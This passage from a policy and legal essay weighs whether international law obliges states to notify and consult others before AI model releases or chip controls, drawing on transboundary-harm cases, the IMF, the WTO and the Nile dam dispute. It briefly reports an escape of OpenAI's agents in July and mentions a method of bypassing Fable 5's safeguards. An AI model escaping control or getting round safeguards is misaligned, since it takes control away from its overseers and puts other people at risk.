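The timetable is a greater obstacle. An 18-day order like the one in June, starting on a random date, would have about a 5% chance of being in force during a two-day annual session. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, six months after the chip rule took effect and four months after the American comment period closes. That session may be the last. The resolution calls for annual meetings, but participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting, while the panel has three years.

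Setting up the two bodies was slow as well. Governments agreed to create them in September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. They then took 11 months to adopt the terms and a little over 10 more to hold the first session. The Assembly can decide by majority vote, so one hostile member cannot block it forever, but the vote would come too late for most release decisions. The Assembly could still adopt a standing rule, for example on when states should notify others, that would be in place before the next decision.

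### What states without frontier developers want

Governments' interest in AI has grown quickly. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Most of these states want something different from what the Security Council focused on at its meeting that month.

Before the Geneva session, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). According to CADE, the co-chairs' summary also includes calls to go beyond access, so that developing countries can build and govern AI themselves.

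By the panel's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have about a tenth of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers. A government in that position may worry less about what a new model could do than about whether its people will be allowed to use it. In a forum open to all states, governments would therefore probably complain more often about being denied access than about risks from models built abroad. American officials who expect such a forum to demand tighter restrictions may be wrong about what most members would ask for.

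A forum open to all states may still fall short of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If civil society and researchers put safety first while governments put capacity first, a government's statement at the UN may leave out much of what worries its own citizens.

### China's new organisation

China has asked for a larger UN role, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as independent of the UN system, though the UN Secretary-General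 attended the signing.

Any state may join. The members so far come mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and none belongs to the G7 or the EU. A council of members makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The priorities are training and access for developing countries, matching those who need AI with those who can supply it, and support for the UN's work. This is close to what governments asked for in Geneva.

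Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries named in the November chip rule, were founding members of China's organisation. They joined four months before the rule, so they cannot have been reacting to it, but they can now also complain about it there. The United States is not a member and would have no duty to answer them there. Kazakhstan joined both China's organisation and the American-led Pax Silica within a month, so at least one government sees no need to choose between them.

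The organisation's published aims do not include reviewing members' decisions about models, and it promises to respect national sovereignty. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capacity and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation's standards or adopt China's. A member that depended on Chinese models and training would also find it hard to object if Beijing withdrew a model, the same problem Britain and Australia face with Washington.

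### Supporters who decide alone

Some governments that advocate universal governance of AI still make their own AI decisions alone. *China's envoy* (Zhang, 2024) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI. Chinese companies publish model weights that people everywhere download, yet accounts of the September meeting mention no Chinese offer to consult anyone before the next release. The EU's representative warned in Geneva against a race to the bottom, and the EU postponed its own rules for high-risk AI by 16 months that same summer.

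This inconsistency makes a government's support for a universal forum weaker evidence, though it does not make the arguments for one wrong. Most UN members have no frontier developer, so they could easily vote for a duty to give notice before releasing a model because it would place no burden on them. Nearly all the burden would fall on the United States and China, which gives Washington a fair reason to discount a majority of that kind.

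The other members could make the duty less one-sided by accepting obligations they can carry out. They could promise to report AI incidents on their territory, investigate misuse when another state asks, and warn others before restricting data centres or materials that foreign developers rely on. China could go first by telling the General Assembly when one of its companies is about to publish the weights of a frontier model.

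## Whether international law already requires notice and consultation

No treaty on AI requires a state to warn others before one of its companies publishes a model's weights. If another rule of international law did, nobody would need to ask China to promise such warnings. Lawyers looking for this duty elsewhere usually start from the no-harm rule, under which a state must not let activities on its territory cause serious damage in another state. Courts developed the rule in disputes about fumes, sea mines and rivers, and later added duties to assess a risk and tell neighbouring states about it.

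### From smelter fumes to a duty to consult

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, crossed the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington state. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is of "serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. They held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter.

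The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied a similar idea in 1949 to a danger that someone else may have created. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing more than 40 sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about them and held it responsible for not warning approaching ships.

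The no-harm rule requires a state to exercise due diligence, which means the care one can expect of a good government. A state that took the reasonable steps open to it has not broken the rule, even if harm crosses its border. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that restates and develops international law, gives the fullest account in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). In its view, the required care grows with the hazard, and governments have to keep up with technological change.

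The Commission's commentary also discusses a dispute from the American Civil War that resembles AI misuse more closely than a smelter does. A British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy used against the Union's merchant ships. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States argued for care in proportion to the danger. In 1872 the arbitrators leaned towards the American view. They also criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they are too weak. The United States won damages from a government that had let a private firm supply a dangerous product to someone who used it against Americans. But the two governments had agreed by treaty on the rules the arbitrators would apply, and no such treaty covers AI.

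A central issue in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) was whether Uruguay had given proper notice before authorising two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to first inform a joint river commission, which had 30 days to decide whether the plans might cause significant damage. If they might, Argentina had 180 days to respond. Uruguay issued the permits without following these steps. It pointed out that the mill companies had told the commission about their plans, but the Court held that this could not replace notice from the government. By the same reasoning, a developer's announcement of a coming model would not count as notice from the US government.

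The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its duty to protect the river. Argentina won a declaration of the procedural breach, and the mill, already running, stayed open. The judgment also went beyond the 1975 treaty by making environmental impact assessment a requirement of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, as McIntyre explains in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*. But each state decides what its assessment contains, according to the International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute*.

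In 2015, the International Court of Justice ruled on two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua and set out the steps a state must follow when it plans an activity. The state must first check whether the activity could cause significant harm across the border. If it could, the state must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the other state in good faith. The Court found that Nicaragua's dredging of a border river posed no such risk, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out a full assessment or notify and consult Costa Rica. Costa Rica breached its duty by building a road along the same river without an assessment, even though Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused significant harm. The Court rejected Costa Rica's argument that an emergency justified skipping the assessment.

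This sequence has a weakness for affected states, because the deciding state carries out the assessment that determines whether it owes them notice.

### What the climate opinion added

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court applied the duty to prevent harm to global environmental problems, even where many states and companies contribute and each one's share is hard to determine. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage by one state to another. It listed risk assessment among the elements of due diligence, along with notification and consultation where appropriate. It also confirmed a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment, partly because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little.

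*A landmark climate verdict*, a note by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says that states owe these climate obligations to the international community as a whole. If states owed AI obligations in the same way, Kenya could complain about a dangerous release without first showing damage in Kenya. But the Court was asked about the climate, and its findings concern the environment.

The Court held that non-binding norms, as well as treaties, can set the standards for judging whether a state has taken enough care. This gives some support to the American worry that discussion turns into regulation. If courts extended the holding to AI, a voluntary testing standard from the G20 could later be evidence of what a careful government does, even in judging a government that had agreed to the standard only because it was voluntary.

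### The 2001 articles

The Commission's articles set out a procedure for applying the no-harm rule. They apply to activities that risk "significant" harm abroad, which means harm that is more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. They cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. A state must require prior authorisation for such an activity and base its decision on an assessment of the risk. If the assessment shows a risk, the state must send affected states the technical information and wait up to six months for their response before it decides.

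Any of the states concerned can then ask for consultations. If these fail, the deciding state may go ahead, though it must still consider the others' interests. The Commission deliberately gave the other states no veto. It cited the Lake Lanoux arbitration between France and Spain, in which the tribunal required genuine consultations but recognised that an affected state might use them in bad faith to paralyse a project. The American objection to foreign control over national decisions therefore does not count against this procedure, though the objection to delay does.

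The Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) gives the full text of Article 11, which lets an affected state explain its concerns in writing and ask for notice without waiting for the deciding state to act. If the deciding state refuses, it must give documented reasons and, on request, consult. It may withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, but must provide as much as it can. If these provisions had applied to the June order on Anthropic's models, Washington could have kept the method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards secret, but could not have refused all explanation. However, the order was a restriction, and the articles deal with dangerous activities.

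In the earlier numerical example, the law determined who paid for the safeguard. The Commission expects the operator to bear the cost of prevention, so the developer would pay for a month's delay. But under its articles, governments should also consider how much each side is prepared to contribute, so the five affected states could still offer to pay.

The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju, who led the Commission's work on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly only took note of them. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. Customary law still binds states to prevent harm, but the six-month wait looks more like a proposal than existing law.

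### How the Espoo Convention does it

States have accepted a binding version of this procedure for construction projects. The 1991 Espoo Convention requires it for listed projects, such as oil refineries, large thermal power stations and plants that enrich nuclear fuel, if they are likely to cause significant harm across a border. The convention applies mainly in Europe. Canada is also a party, but the United States signed and never ratified it, and China has not joined.

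If a government plans a nuclear power station near its border, it must notify the neighbouring state no later than it informs its own public. The notice must describe the project and the decision the government may take, and set a reasonable time for a reply. If the neighbour wants to take part, it receives an assessment that covers alternatives (including not building), ways to limit damage, and gaps in what is known. People in the neighbouring country can also comment. The two governments then consult, and the deciding government sends the neighbour its final decision and the reasons for it.

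Another state can challenge the deciding state's view of whether there is a risk. Ukraine denied that a shipping canal it was digging through the Danube delta would significantly affect Romania. Romania asked for an inquiry in 2004, and in July 2006 a commission of experts concluded that significant effects were likely. An inquiry that long would be too slow for most decisions about releasing a model, but it could help with a dispute over a data centre that will stand for decades.

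### Where AI fits badly

The 2001 articles cover only harm that results from an activity's physical consequences. The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary, social and economic policies. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the possibility that someone will use the weapons in a war. Publishing a model's weights is more like the second case, because harm occurs only if someone decides to misuse them. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July was more like the first, since no outsider chose to cause it, but the damage came through software and not through an explosion or fumes.

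Data centres fit the articles much better than models do, because they use water and electricity and their power stations pollute. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers via Transboundary Harm* applies due diligence to data centres, using data on 247 AI-related projects announced between 2018 and 2025. The Espoo list does not name data centres, but it could cover a large gas-fired power station built to supply one.

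When someone abroad misuses a model, the harm depends on that person's actions as well as on the decision of the state concerned. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives two conditions for due diligence. The state must have power over the source of the risk, and it must know of or anticipate the risk. Suppose someone in a third country uses an American model to attack a Kenyan hospital. If the model runs on a server in Virginia, American authorities can have the attacker's account closed once they know. If the attacker has downloaded the weights, the authorities cannot cut off access this way, and the duty to stop the attack falls mainly on the country where the attacker is.

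The rule therefore fits a hosted model better than open weights, which the deciding state can control only until they are published. That is a good reason to require notice before publication, but such a requirement would go beyond the existing cases.

The Commission's version of due diligence includes reasonable efforts to identify risky activities, so a government that avoided testing models in order not to know about the danger could fall short of it. The United States is in any case starting to learn what models can do, through the National Security Agency's classified benchmark. If the results showed that a model could disable foreign hospitals, the government would know of a danger to other states, as Albania did.

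The procedure in the articles also depends on the government authorising the activity, which gives other states a decision to comment on. The United States has no licensing system for models. Lacking one would be no excuse under the articles, because they require prior authorisation, and the *Alabama* arbitrators did not accept weak laws as an excuse either. But the articles are not binding, so they do not oblige the United States to create a licensing system.

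*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out that experts also disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. The Commission measures risk by combining the probability of harm with its size. If a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths abroad, the expected toll is 100, but if the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 0.1. Competent assessors could arrive at either probability for the same model, and a government that wants the release will prefer the lower one. In the climate opinion, the Court could set a strict standard because it considered the risk beyond dispute, based on the reports of the UN's climate science panel. Governments have no comparable body of agreed evidence on AI, though the new scientific panel may eventually provide one.

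Six months is also a long time in AI. If the United States had sent out a notice about Mythos Preview in April 2026 and allowed the full six months, the last replies could have arrived in October, four months after a model of the same class reached the public. But six months is the maximum, and governments could agree on a few weeks for AI models. A state deciding on open weights would have to notify every other state, while under Espoo it usually notifies only a few neighbours.

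### What lawyers say about a wider duty

Few lawyers have applied the no-harm rule to frontier models in any detail. Most of the relevant debate is about whether due diligence applies beyond the environment at all. Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's new project on due diligence, writes in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (2026) that scholars used to treat it as a duty in its own right, but many now see it as a standard of care attached to another duty, such as preventing pollution or genocide. On the newer view, lawyers first have to find a duty to prevent harm from AI, whereas a government could owe due diligence over AI directly on the older one.

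Supporters of a wider duty can rely on the old principle that a state must use what it has without injuring others. Foster (2024), in *Due Regard for Future Generations?*, reads this principle as protecting the legal rights and interests of other states and argues that it becomes more significant as people become more interdependent. The Corfu Channel case also supports a wider duty, because it concerned mines and shipping, not pollution. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, reports in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal* that several governments argued during the climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm. He adds that a purely territorial idea of the duty may suit cyberspace badly, and that better technology raises the standard of what a state ought to know.

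But Oyarzábal also warns against using environmental law as the template for other areas of law. He suggests treating the no-harm rule as the general foundation, and the threshold of significant harm and the duty to assess impacts as features of its environmental branch. If the Commission agrees, affected states could invoke the no-harm rule in disputes over AI, but they would need another legal basis for requiring the assessment that triggers notice.

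The sceptics' best evidence comes from the law on cyber operations, a common form of model misuse. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. UNIDIR reports that some states consider it binding and others do not. A second report, in 2021, said that the norm applies only when a state is aware of the wrongful act or has been notified of it in good faith, and did not require states to monitor everything. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* finds that the duty has expanded in environmental law but does not seem to have done so for cyber operations. It cites the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to the law in this area, who saw no duty to prevent such operations in advance.

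*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* shows that liability can be unsettled even after harm has occurred. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. If even the developer's responsibility is uncertain, it is harder still to show that its government was legally required to warn anyone.

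The sceptics are right about current law. In more than a decade, states have not agreed to make cyber due diligence binding, and a duty to give notice of AI releases would go further. Supporters have the better argument about how the law should change, at least for grave dangers that a government already knows about.

Human rights due diligence is a separate matter despite the similar name. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a UN report's recommendation that states look for and remedy the risks AI poses to people's rights. A government could do all of that without telling another government about a model release.

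### Denied access

The no-harm rule gives nobody a general right to another state's technology. A Frankfurt bank without Mythos Preview was worse off than an American company that had it, but the United States had not damaged the bank's property. The Commission also excluded economic policies, a description that closely fits an export control.

Suddenly withdrawing access to a model could cause physical harm. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi uses an American model to spot dangerous drug combinations, loses access overnight, and a patient dies. Kenya could argue that the United States knew hospitals relied on the model and should at least have warned them. That is a good argument for a transition period but a weak claim under the no-harm rule. The rule covers dangers that a state allows to leave its territory and does not oblige the state to keep supplying a service.

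International human rights law provides little more support for a duty to notify or consult. The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, but the United States never ratified it, and the right does not entitle anyone to a particular foreign product. A state can complain about export restrictions under trade law, subject to the security exception.

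The Commission's commentary cites a closer precedent for notice of restrictions, a 1971 resolution on certain harmful chemicals by the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies. Members had to notify one another before taking protective measures against such a chemical if those measures could significantly affect other members' economies and trade. A similar agreement on AI would have required the United States to warn its partners before it cut off Fable 5 or introduced the November chip rule. But the OECD's members had agreed to that duty, and other states could not have demanded it under the no-harm rule.

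### Which decisions have the strongest claim

States have the strongest legal claim to prior notice when a neighbour plans a data-centre power station near their border, because existing law already covers such projects. Most affected states are more worried about models. Among decisions on models, their claim is strongest when a government is deciding whether to allow the release of open weights and its own tests show that the model could help someone kill many people or disable vital services abroad. The government would then know about a grave danger that it can prevent only before the weights are published. The Corfu Channel and *Alabama* cases support a duty to act in that situation, but no court has applied them to software that someone else misuses.

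The claim is weaker for a hosted model, because the government can still intervene after the release, and weaker still for a release limited to vetted users. The no-harm rule supports no such claim when a government decides to withhold a model or chips.

The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice whether the duty to prevent harm covers software that other people misuse. The request needs only a majority vote, and no state can veto it. But the Court's climate opinion came almost 28 months after the Assembly requested it, and advisory opinions do not bind states. A lawsuit would produce a binding judgment, but neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so each would have to consent to the case in some other way. The International Law Commission's project could clarify whether due diligence applies to cyber operations, though an earlier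 study group of the International Law Association gave up for lack of a workable method, according to Oyarzábal.

A treaty could settle more than any of these. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, suggests that the UN could broker cross-border agreements on AI and perhaps help make them enforceable law. Governments could copy the Espoo procedure, listing the releases that require notice and setting a response time of weeks. The Commission decided against a list in 2001 because technology would soon make it out of date, so the parties would need a quick way to amend theirs. They could also require notice of export restrictions, which a ruling on the no-harm rule is unlikely to do. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and this one would achieve little without the United States and China.

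## Whether discussion abroad changes a national decision

Without a treaty on AI, an affected state can usually only argue its case and hope that the deciding state changes course. Governments have argued like this for decades over interest rates, product rules and rivers, where one can compare what a state planned before a meeting with what it did afterwards. A forum deserves credit only if the state would otherwise have acted differently. By that standard, the G7 deserves little credit for the reversal of the June 2026 order, because Anthropic's talks with Washington are enough to explain it.

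### The Federal Reserve and the "taper tantrum"

In 2013 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was buying $85 billion of bonds a month to hold down long-term interest rates. Low returns at home had led many investors to put money into India, Brazil and other emerging economies. On 22 May the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the Fed might slow its purchases within a few meetings. Investors immediately began pulling their money out, months before the Fed reduced its purchases. The press called the episode the "taper tantrum".

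The economists Kaushik Basu, Barry Eichengreen and Poonam Gupta found that the Indian rupee fell by 18% at one point, which made dollar debts more expensive to repay. Eichengreen and Gupta also compared exchange rates, currency reserves and share prices across emerging economies between April and August. Countries with large financial markets suffered most, probably because investors could sell there easily. Countries whose external deficits had widened in the preceding years also did worse, but low public debt and large reserves gave no protection. Even a fairly well-run economy could therefore suffer from an American decision it had no say in.

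The emerging economies raised the matter in the G20, which includes several of them and the United States. They mainly asked the Fed to act carefully and give warning. In July 2013 the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors agreed that changes in monetary policy would "continue to be carefully calibrated and clearly communicated", and the leaders repeated this in St Petersburg on 6 September. Because the text said "continue", the Fed could accept it without admitting a mistake.

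Twelve days later the Fed surprised investors by leaving its purchases at $85 billion. It gave a domestic reason, though the timing might suggest that the G20 had an effect. Interest rates on ten-year US government bonds had risen from about 2% to nearly 3% since May, and the Fed said tighter credit could slow the American recovery. It announced the first cut in December.

Investors sold off emerging-market assets again that winter. On 29 January 2014 the Fed announced a second cut to its bond purchases, in a statement that did not mention emerging markets. The next day Raghuram Rajan, governor of India's central bank, complained that international monetary cooperation had broken down. Janet Yellen, who succeeded Bernanke a few days later, told Congress that the turmoil did not pose a substantial risk to the American outlook. This implied that the Fed would take foreign losses into account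 if they harmed the American economy. Later in February the G20's central banks promised to be "mindful of impacts on the global economy", and the Fed kept cutting its purchases until they ended in October.

### What the IMF could say about it

The IMF's *Decision on Bilateral and Multilateral Surveillance* (2012) gave it a new instrument, which took effect in January 2013, four months before Bernanke spoke. "Surveillance" is the Fund's word for its regular reviews of members' policies. Under the decision, the Fund may discuss how a member's policies affect the international monetary system and suggest alternatives that would serve the system better. The alternatives must still promote the member's own stability, and the Fund "may not and will not require" the member to adopt them. The Fund also gives members the benefit of any reasonable doubt about whether they are following its principles.

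So if the Fed was keeping the American economy stable, the IMF could only describe the damage in India and suggest a less harmful policy. When the IMF announced the decision, it noted that only an amendment to its founding treaty could change members' obligations. An amendment needs 85% of the votes, and the United States holds more than 15%, so it can block any amendment.

Opinions of the IMF's influence were low from the start. The Bretton Woods Project, which is often critical of the IMF, points out in *Revamped IMF surveillance lacks influence* (2012) that surveillance reviews are the IMF's chief means of advising or criticising a country that has no IMF loan. A borrower that ignores the advice may lose its next payment, but the United States does not borrow from the IMF. In 2009 the IMF's own evaluators had found its dealings with members least effective in advanced and large emerging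 economies, whose policies affect other countries most.

The IMF's directors were more positive in 2014, when they saw significant progress in linking its reviews of individual countries with its reviews of the world economy. But their judgement was about how the Fund worked and did not show that any member had changed a policy. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF's ISD*, a 2024 paper on the same decision, acknowledges that the decision's success depends on members' commitment to cooperation as well as on the quality of the Fund's analysis.

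The IMF made discussion of large economies' policies better informed. According to its *Spillover Reports*, since 2011 it has studied how these policies affect other countries, and a 2012 decision also lets it encourage other forums to discuss these effects. An Indian minister could therefore cite a neutral estimate instead of one from New Delhi. No forum has yet produced such an estimate for an American decision on an AI model or chips.

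### Rajan's proposal and the Fed's reply

Rajan suggested a modest remedy at the Brookings Institution in April 2014. Large central banks could keep their domestic mandates but interpret them more broadly, considering how other countries would react over time. For example, if a cut in bond purchases weakens India, India may build up dollar reserves and buy less from abroad, which eventually affects American exporters.

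Two years later, in the World Economic Forum's *Why the global economy needs new rules* (2016), he called for rules, arguing that a central bank's duties at home should not always override its country's responsibilities abroad. He and the economist Prachi Mishra proposed grading policies like traffic lights. Policies with few harmful spillovers would be green, those a country should use only temporarily orange, and those it should never use red. The grade would depend on a policy's effects over time, because a policy that hurts other countries at first may help them later by reviving trade. According to their summary for VoxEU, countries would have to follow rules they had all accepted but would not have to coordinate their policies.

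In the earlier invented example, releasing the model without a safeguard would be a clear candidate for red. Releasing it with the safeguard helped the world as a whole but still hurt the five other states, so governments would have to decide in advance whether such a release was orange or green. Grading would let them have this argument about a class of decisions before any one government had a particular decision to defend. But someone would have to measure the spillovers, and economists still disagree about the spillovers of monetary policy despite having decades of data.

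The Fed's leaders did not accept that they needed such rules. In a 2015 lecture at the IMF, after leaving office, Bernanke argued that easier money in the United States also raises American demand for foreign goods, and that countries can limit the financial risks through their own regulation. Jerome Powell, a later chairman, said in 2018 that people often exaggerate the Fed's influence on financial conditions abroad. He also promised to explain the Fed's plans as clearly as possible to avoid disruption. Both men's arguments resemble the economists' case against coordination. No international body has adopted the grades.

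The Fed may have learned to give more warning. It signalled its next slowdown in bond purchases, in November 2021, months ahead, and emerging markets stayed fairly calm. Such notice was close to what the G20 had asked for in 2013. But the tantrum had also raised interest rates for Americans, so the Fed had its own reason to avoid another. At most, the forums added some pressure for clearer notice. There is no good evidence that they changed the amount or timing of the Fed's purchases.

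### Product rules at the WTO

Governments routinely complain about each other's rules in two WTO committees, one on technical barriers to trade, such as labelling and safety requirements for goods, and the other on food safety and animal and plant health. The procedure is close to consultation as defined here. A government must notify other members of a draft rule if it departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade (Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini, 2020, *The role of WTO Committees through the lens of Specific Trade Concerns*). The others should have at least 60 days to comment, and the government must take their comments into account before it adopts the rule. A member that is still unhappy can raise a "specific trade concern" in the committee, where the government has to explain itself in front of the other members.

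Governments do not always follow the procedure. Cassehgari Posada and her colleagues, who all worked at the WTO, studied 555 concerns about technical barriers from 1995 to 2018. Only 46% were about drafts that a government had notified in time, while 22% were about measures notified after adoption and 32% were about measures never notified. In January 2006, for instance, China notified rules on wireless network products one day before they took effect, and the European Communities complained that this left no chance to comment. The US chip rule of November 2026, which gave three days' notice, would have drawn the same complaint if it had been a product rule.

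Members mostly asked for explanations or objected that a rule was stricter than its purpose required. Sometimes they got a delay. Malaysia twice postponed its plan to require hologram stickers on medicines after the United States raised the issue. The American delegate still wanted a proper notification, because the postponements had not given other members a chance to comment on the rule.

According to the WTO, members discussed 201 concerns about technical barriers and 79 about food, animals and plants in the committees in the year to October 2025. It classed 21 of these as persistent, which in the food committee meant they had come up at least 16 times. Food Safety News' *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (2026) reports that the food committee dealt with 79 concerns at its June 2026 meeting alone, up from 76 in March and 71 the previous November.

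Many trade concerns raised at the WTO are at least partly resolved. Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025) says that the food committee discussed 80 concerns in 2024 and that members reported 41 as resolved. But one dispute, over import restrictions linked to mad cow disease, had come up 53 times since 2004. In November 2025 WTO staff published their first count for the Council for Trade in Goods, the body above these committees. Members had reported nearly half of the concerns raised there since 1995 as partly or fully resolved, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members welcome progress on trade concerns, how to improve notifications* (2025).

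"Resolved" here means that members said the concern was resolved. The Committee on Market Access, which deals with tariffs and other trade restrictions, adopted a similar procedure in March 2026. WTO staff will record a concern as settled when members indicate that it is, according to Global Trade Magazine's *WTO Adopts New Procedure for Tracking Resolved Trade Concerns* (2026). A member might report a concern as resolved because the other side amended its rule, but it might also do so when the other side's decision hasn't changed, because its own exporters have adapted or it has received a good explanation.

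### Whether governments altered their rules

*Backtracking Under Scrutiny* (Lam 2026), a working paper by a doctoral candidate, comes closer to measuring changed decisions. Lam collected 50,599 draft rules that governments notified to the two committees between 2010 and 2024 and looked for later notices of changes. Governments modified or withdrew 3,434 of them, a little under 7%. In the Canadian example from Lam's statistical model, the chance that a government would modify a rule was 6.1% without a foreign comment and 10.8% with one. If the comments caused that difference, they led governments to modify about five of every 100 rules that drew one.

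The estimate could be too high. Lam counts a rule as modified if the government later filed anything beyond a notice of adoption, which can include an extension of the comment period. A foreign government that asked for more time and got it would then appear to have changed the rule. Governments may also choose to comment on drafts that domestic firms are already fighting, which might have changed anyway. The estimate could also be too low, because the data on comments come only from the European Union's website, so Lam misses comments exchanged among other members. A government may also improve its final text without filing a notice. Still, an effect of a few rules in every hundred is plausible.

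Horn, Mavroidis and Wijkström's *In the Shadow of the DSU* (2013) found that the overwhelming majority of concerns never became formal disputes, and Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) reports that trading partners usually deal with such concerns. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues add that concerns about a draft are less likely to become disputes than concerns about a rule already in force. Part of this difference is almost automatic, since a member would rarely sue over a draft. A government can also change a draft more easily than a law, because no official has begun to enforce it and no company has spent money on complying.

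Even rivals answer each other under this system. When China commented on a draft EU regulation on digitalisation and product standards, the European Union (2026) thanked it and replied point by point in writing. China got less from its comments on a draft EU cybersecurity law. In April 2026 it asked the EU to delete provisions on "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" and threatened countermeasures, according to Yicai Global's *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*. In June it was still criticising the same provisions at the WTO, as Kanth (2026) reported for the Third World Network. China was heard early, while the law was still a draft, but the provisions arose from the EU's suspicion of Chinese suppliers, which a better explanation of the details could not remove.

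### Emergencies and AI at the WTO

The agreement on technical barriers lets a government adopt a rule before notifying other governments if it faces an urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security. It must then notify them immediately, state the problem, accept comments and take them into account. Governments seem to have used this exception sparingly. Emergency rules and rules made by local governments together made up only 4% of notifications about technical barriers between 1995 and 2017, according to Cassehgari Posada and colleagues. The exception has therefore not become the usual route, even though it covers national security, but most of the notified rules deal with matters like bottle labels and car tyres, where a government could not plausibly claim an emergency.

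The US order of June 2026 fell outside this system. The agreement covers the characteristics of goods, but the order restricted who could use two models, which customers reached mostly over the internet. If the same duties had applied, the US government could still have cut off access that evening, but it would have had to notify other governments and receive their comments.

Governments have notified some AI measures. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, more than two years before adopting it. In March 2026 Britain notified rules on marketing terms that sellers may use only for authorised automated vehicles, as listed by the Czech standards office, ÚNMZ (2026). Both measures regulate what companies may sell in the notifying government's own market. The procedure was not designed for release decisions or export controls, which mainly affect people in other markets.

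AI also fits awkwardly into categories made for physical products. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* points out that companies embed it in both goods and services, but the agreement on technical barriers covers only goods. At an earlier committee session on digital products, members noted that the properties of AI systems change as they evolve, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*. A comment on the first version of a model may therefore be out of date before the 60-day comment period ends.

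### The Ethiopian dam at the Security Council

The dispute over the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam shows what happens when each side thinks it has too much to lose by giving way. Ethiopia began building the dam on the Blue Nile in 2011 to generate electricity, which about half its people lacked. Egypt gets more than 90% of its fresh water from the Nile, and most of that water comes from Ethiopia. If Ethiopia filled the reservoir quickly or held water back in a drought, Egyptian farmers could lose their harvests. Sudan, which lies between the two, worried about the safety of its own dams.

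The three countries signed a declaration of principles in 2015 but could not agree on how fast Ethiopia should fill the reservoir or how much water it should release in dry years. In June 2020, weeks before the first filling, Egypt turned to the Security Council. At a meeting on 29 June, Egypt said the dam could threaten its existence, and it wanted Ethiopia to wait for an agreement. Ethiopia replied that the matter did not belong in the Council. Most members supported talks led by the African Union, and Ethiopia began to fill the reservoir in July.

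The same thing happened a year later. Egypt and Sudan obtained a second Council meeting, on 8 July 2021, and Tunisia circulated a draft resolution calling for a binding agreement within six months and for Ethiopia to stop filling in the meantime. The Council never voted on it. Three days before the meeting, Ethiopia had told Egypt that the second filling had started, without consulting it first.

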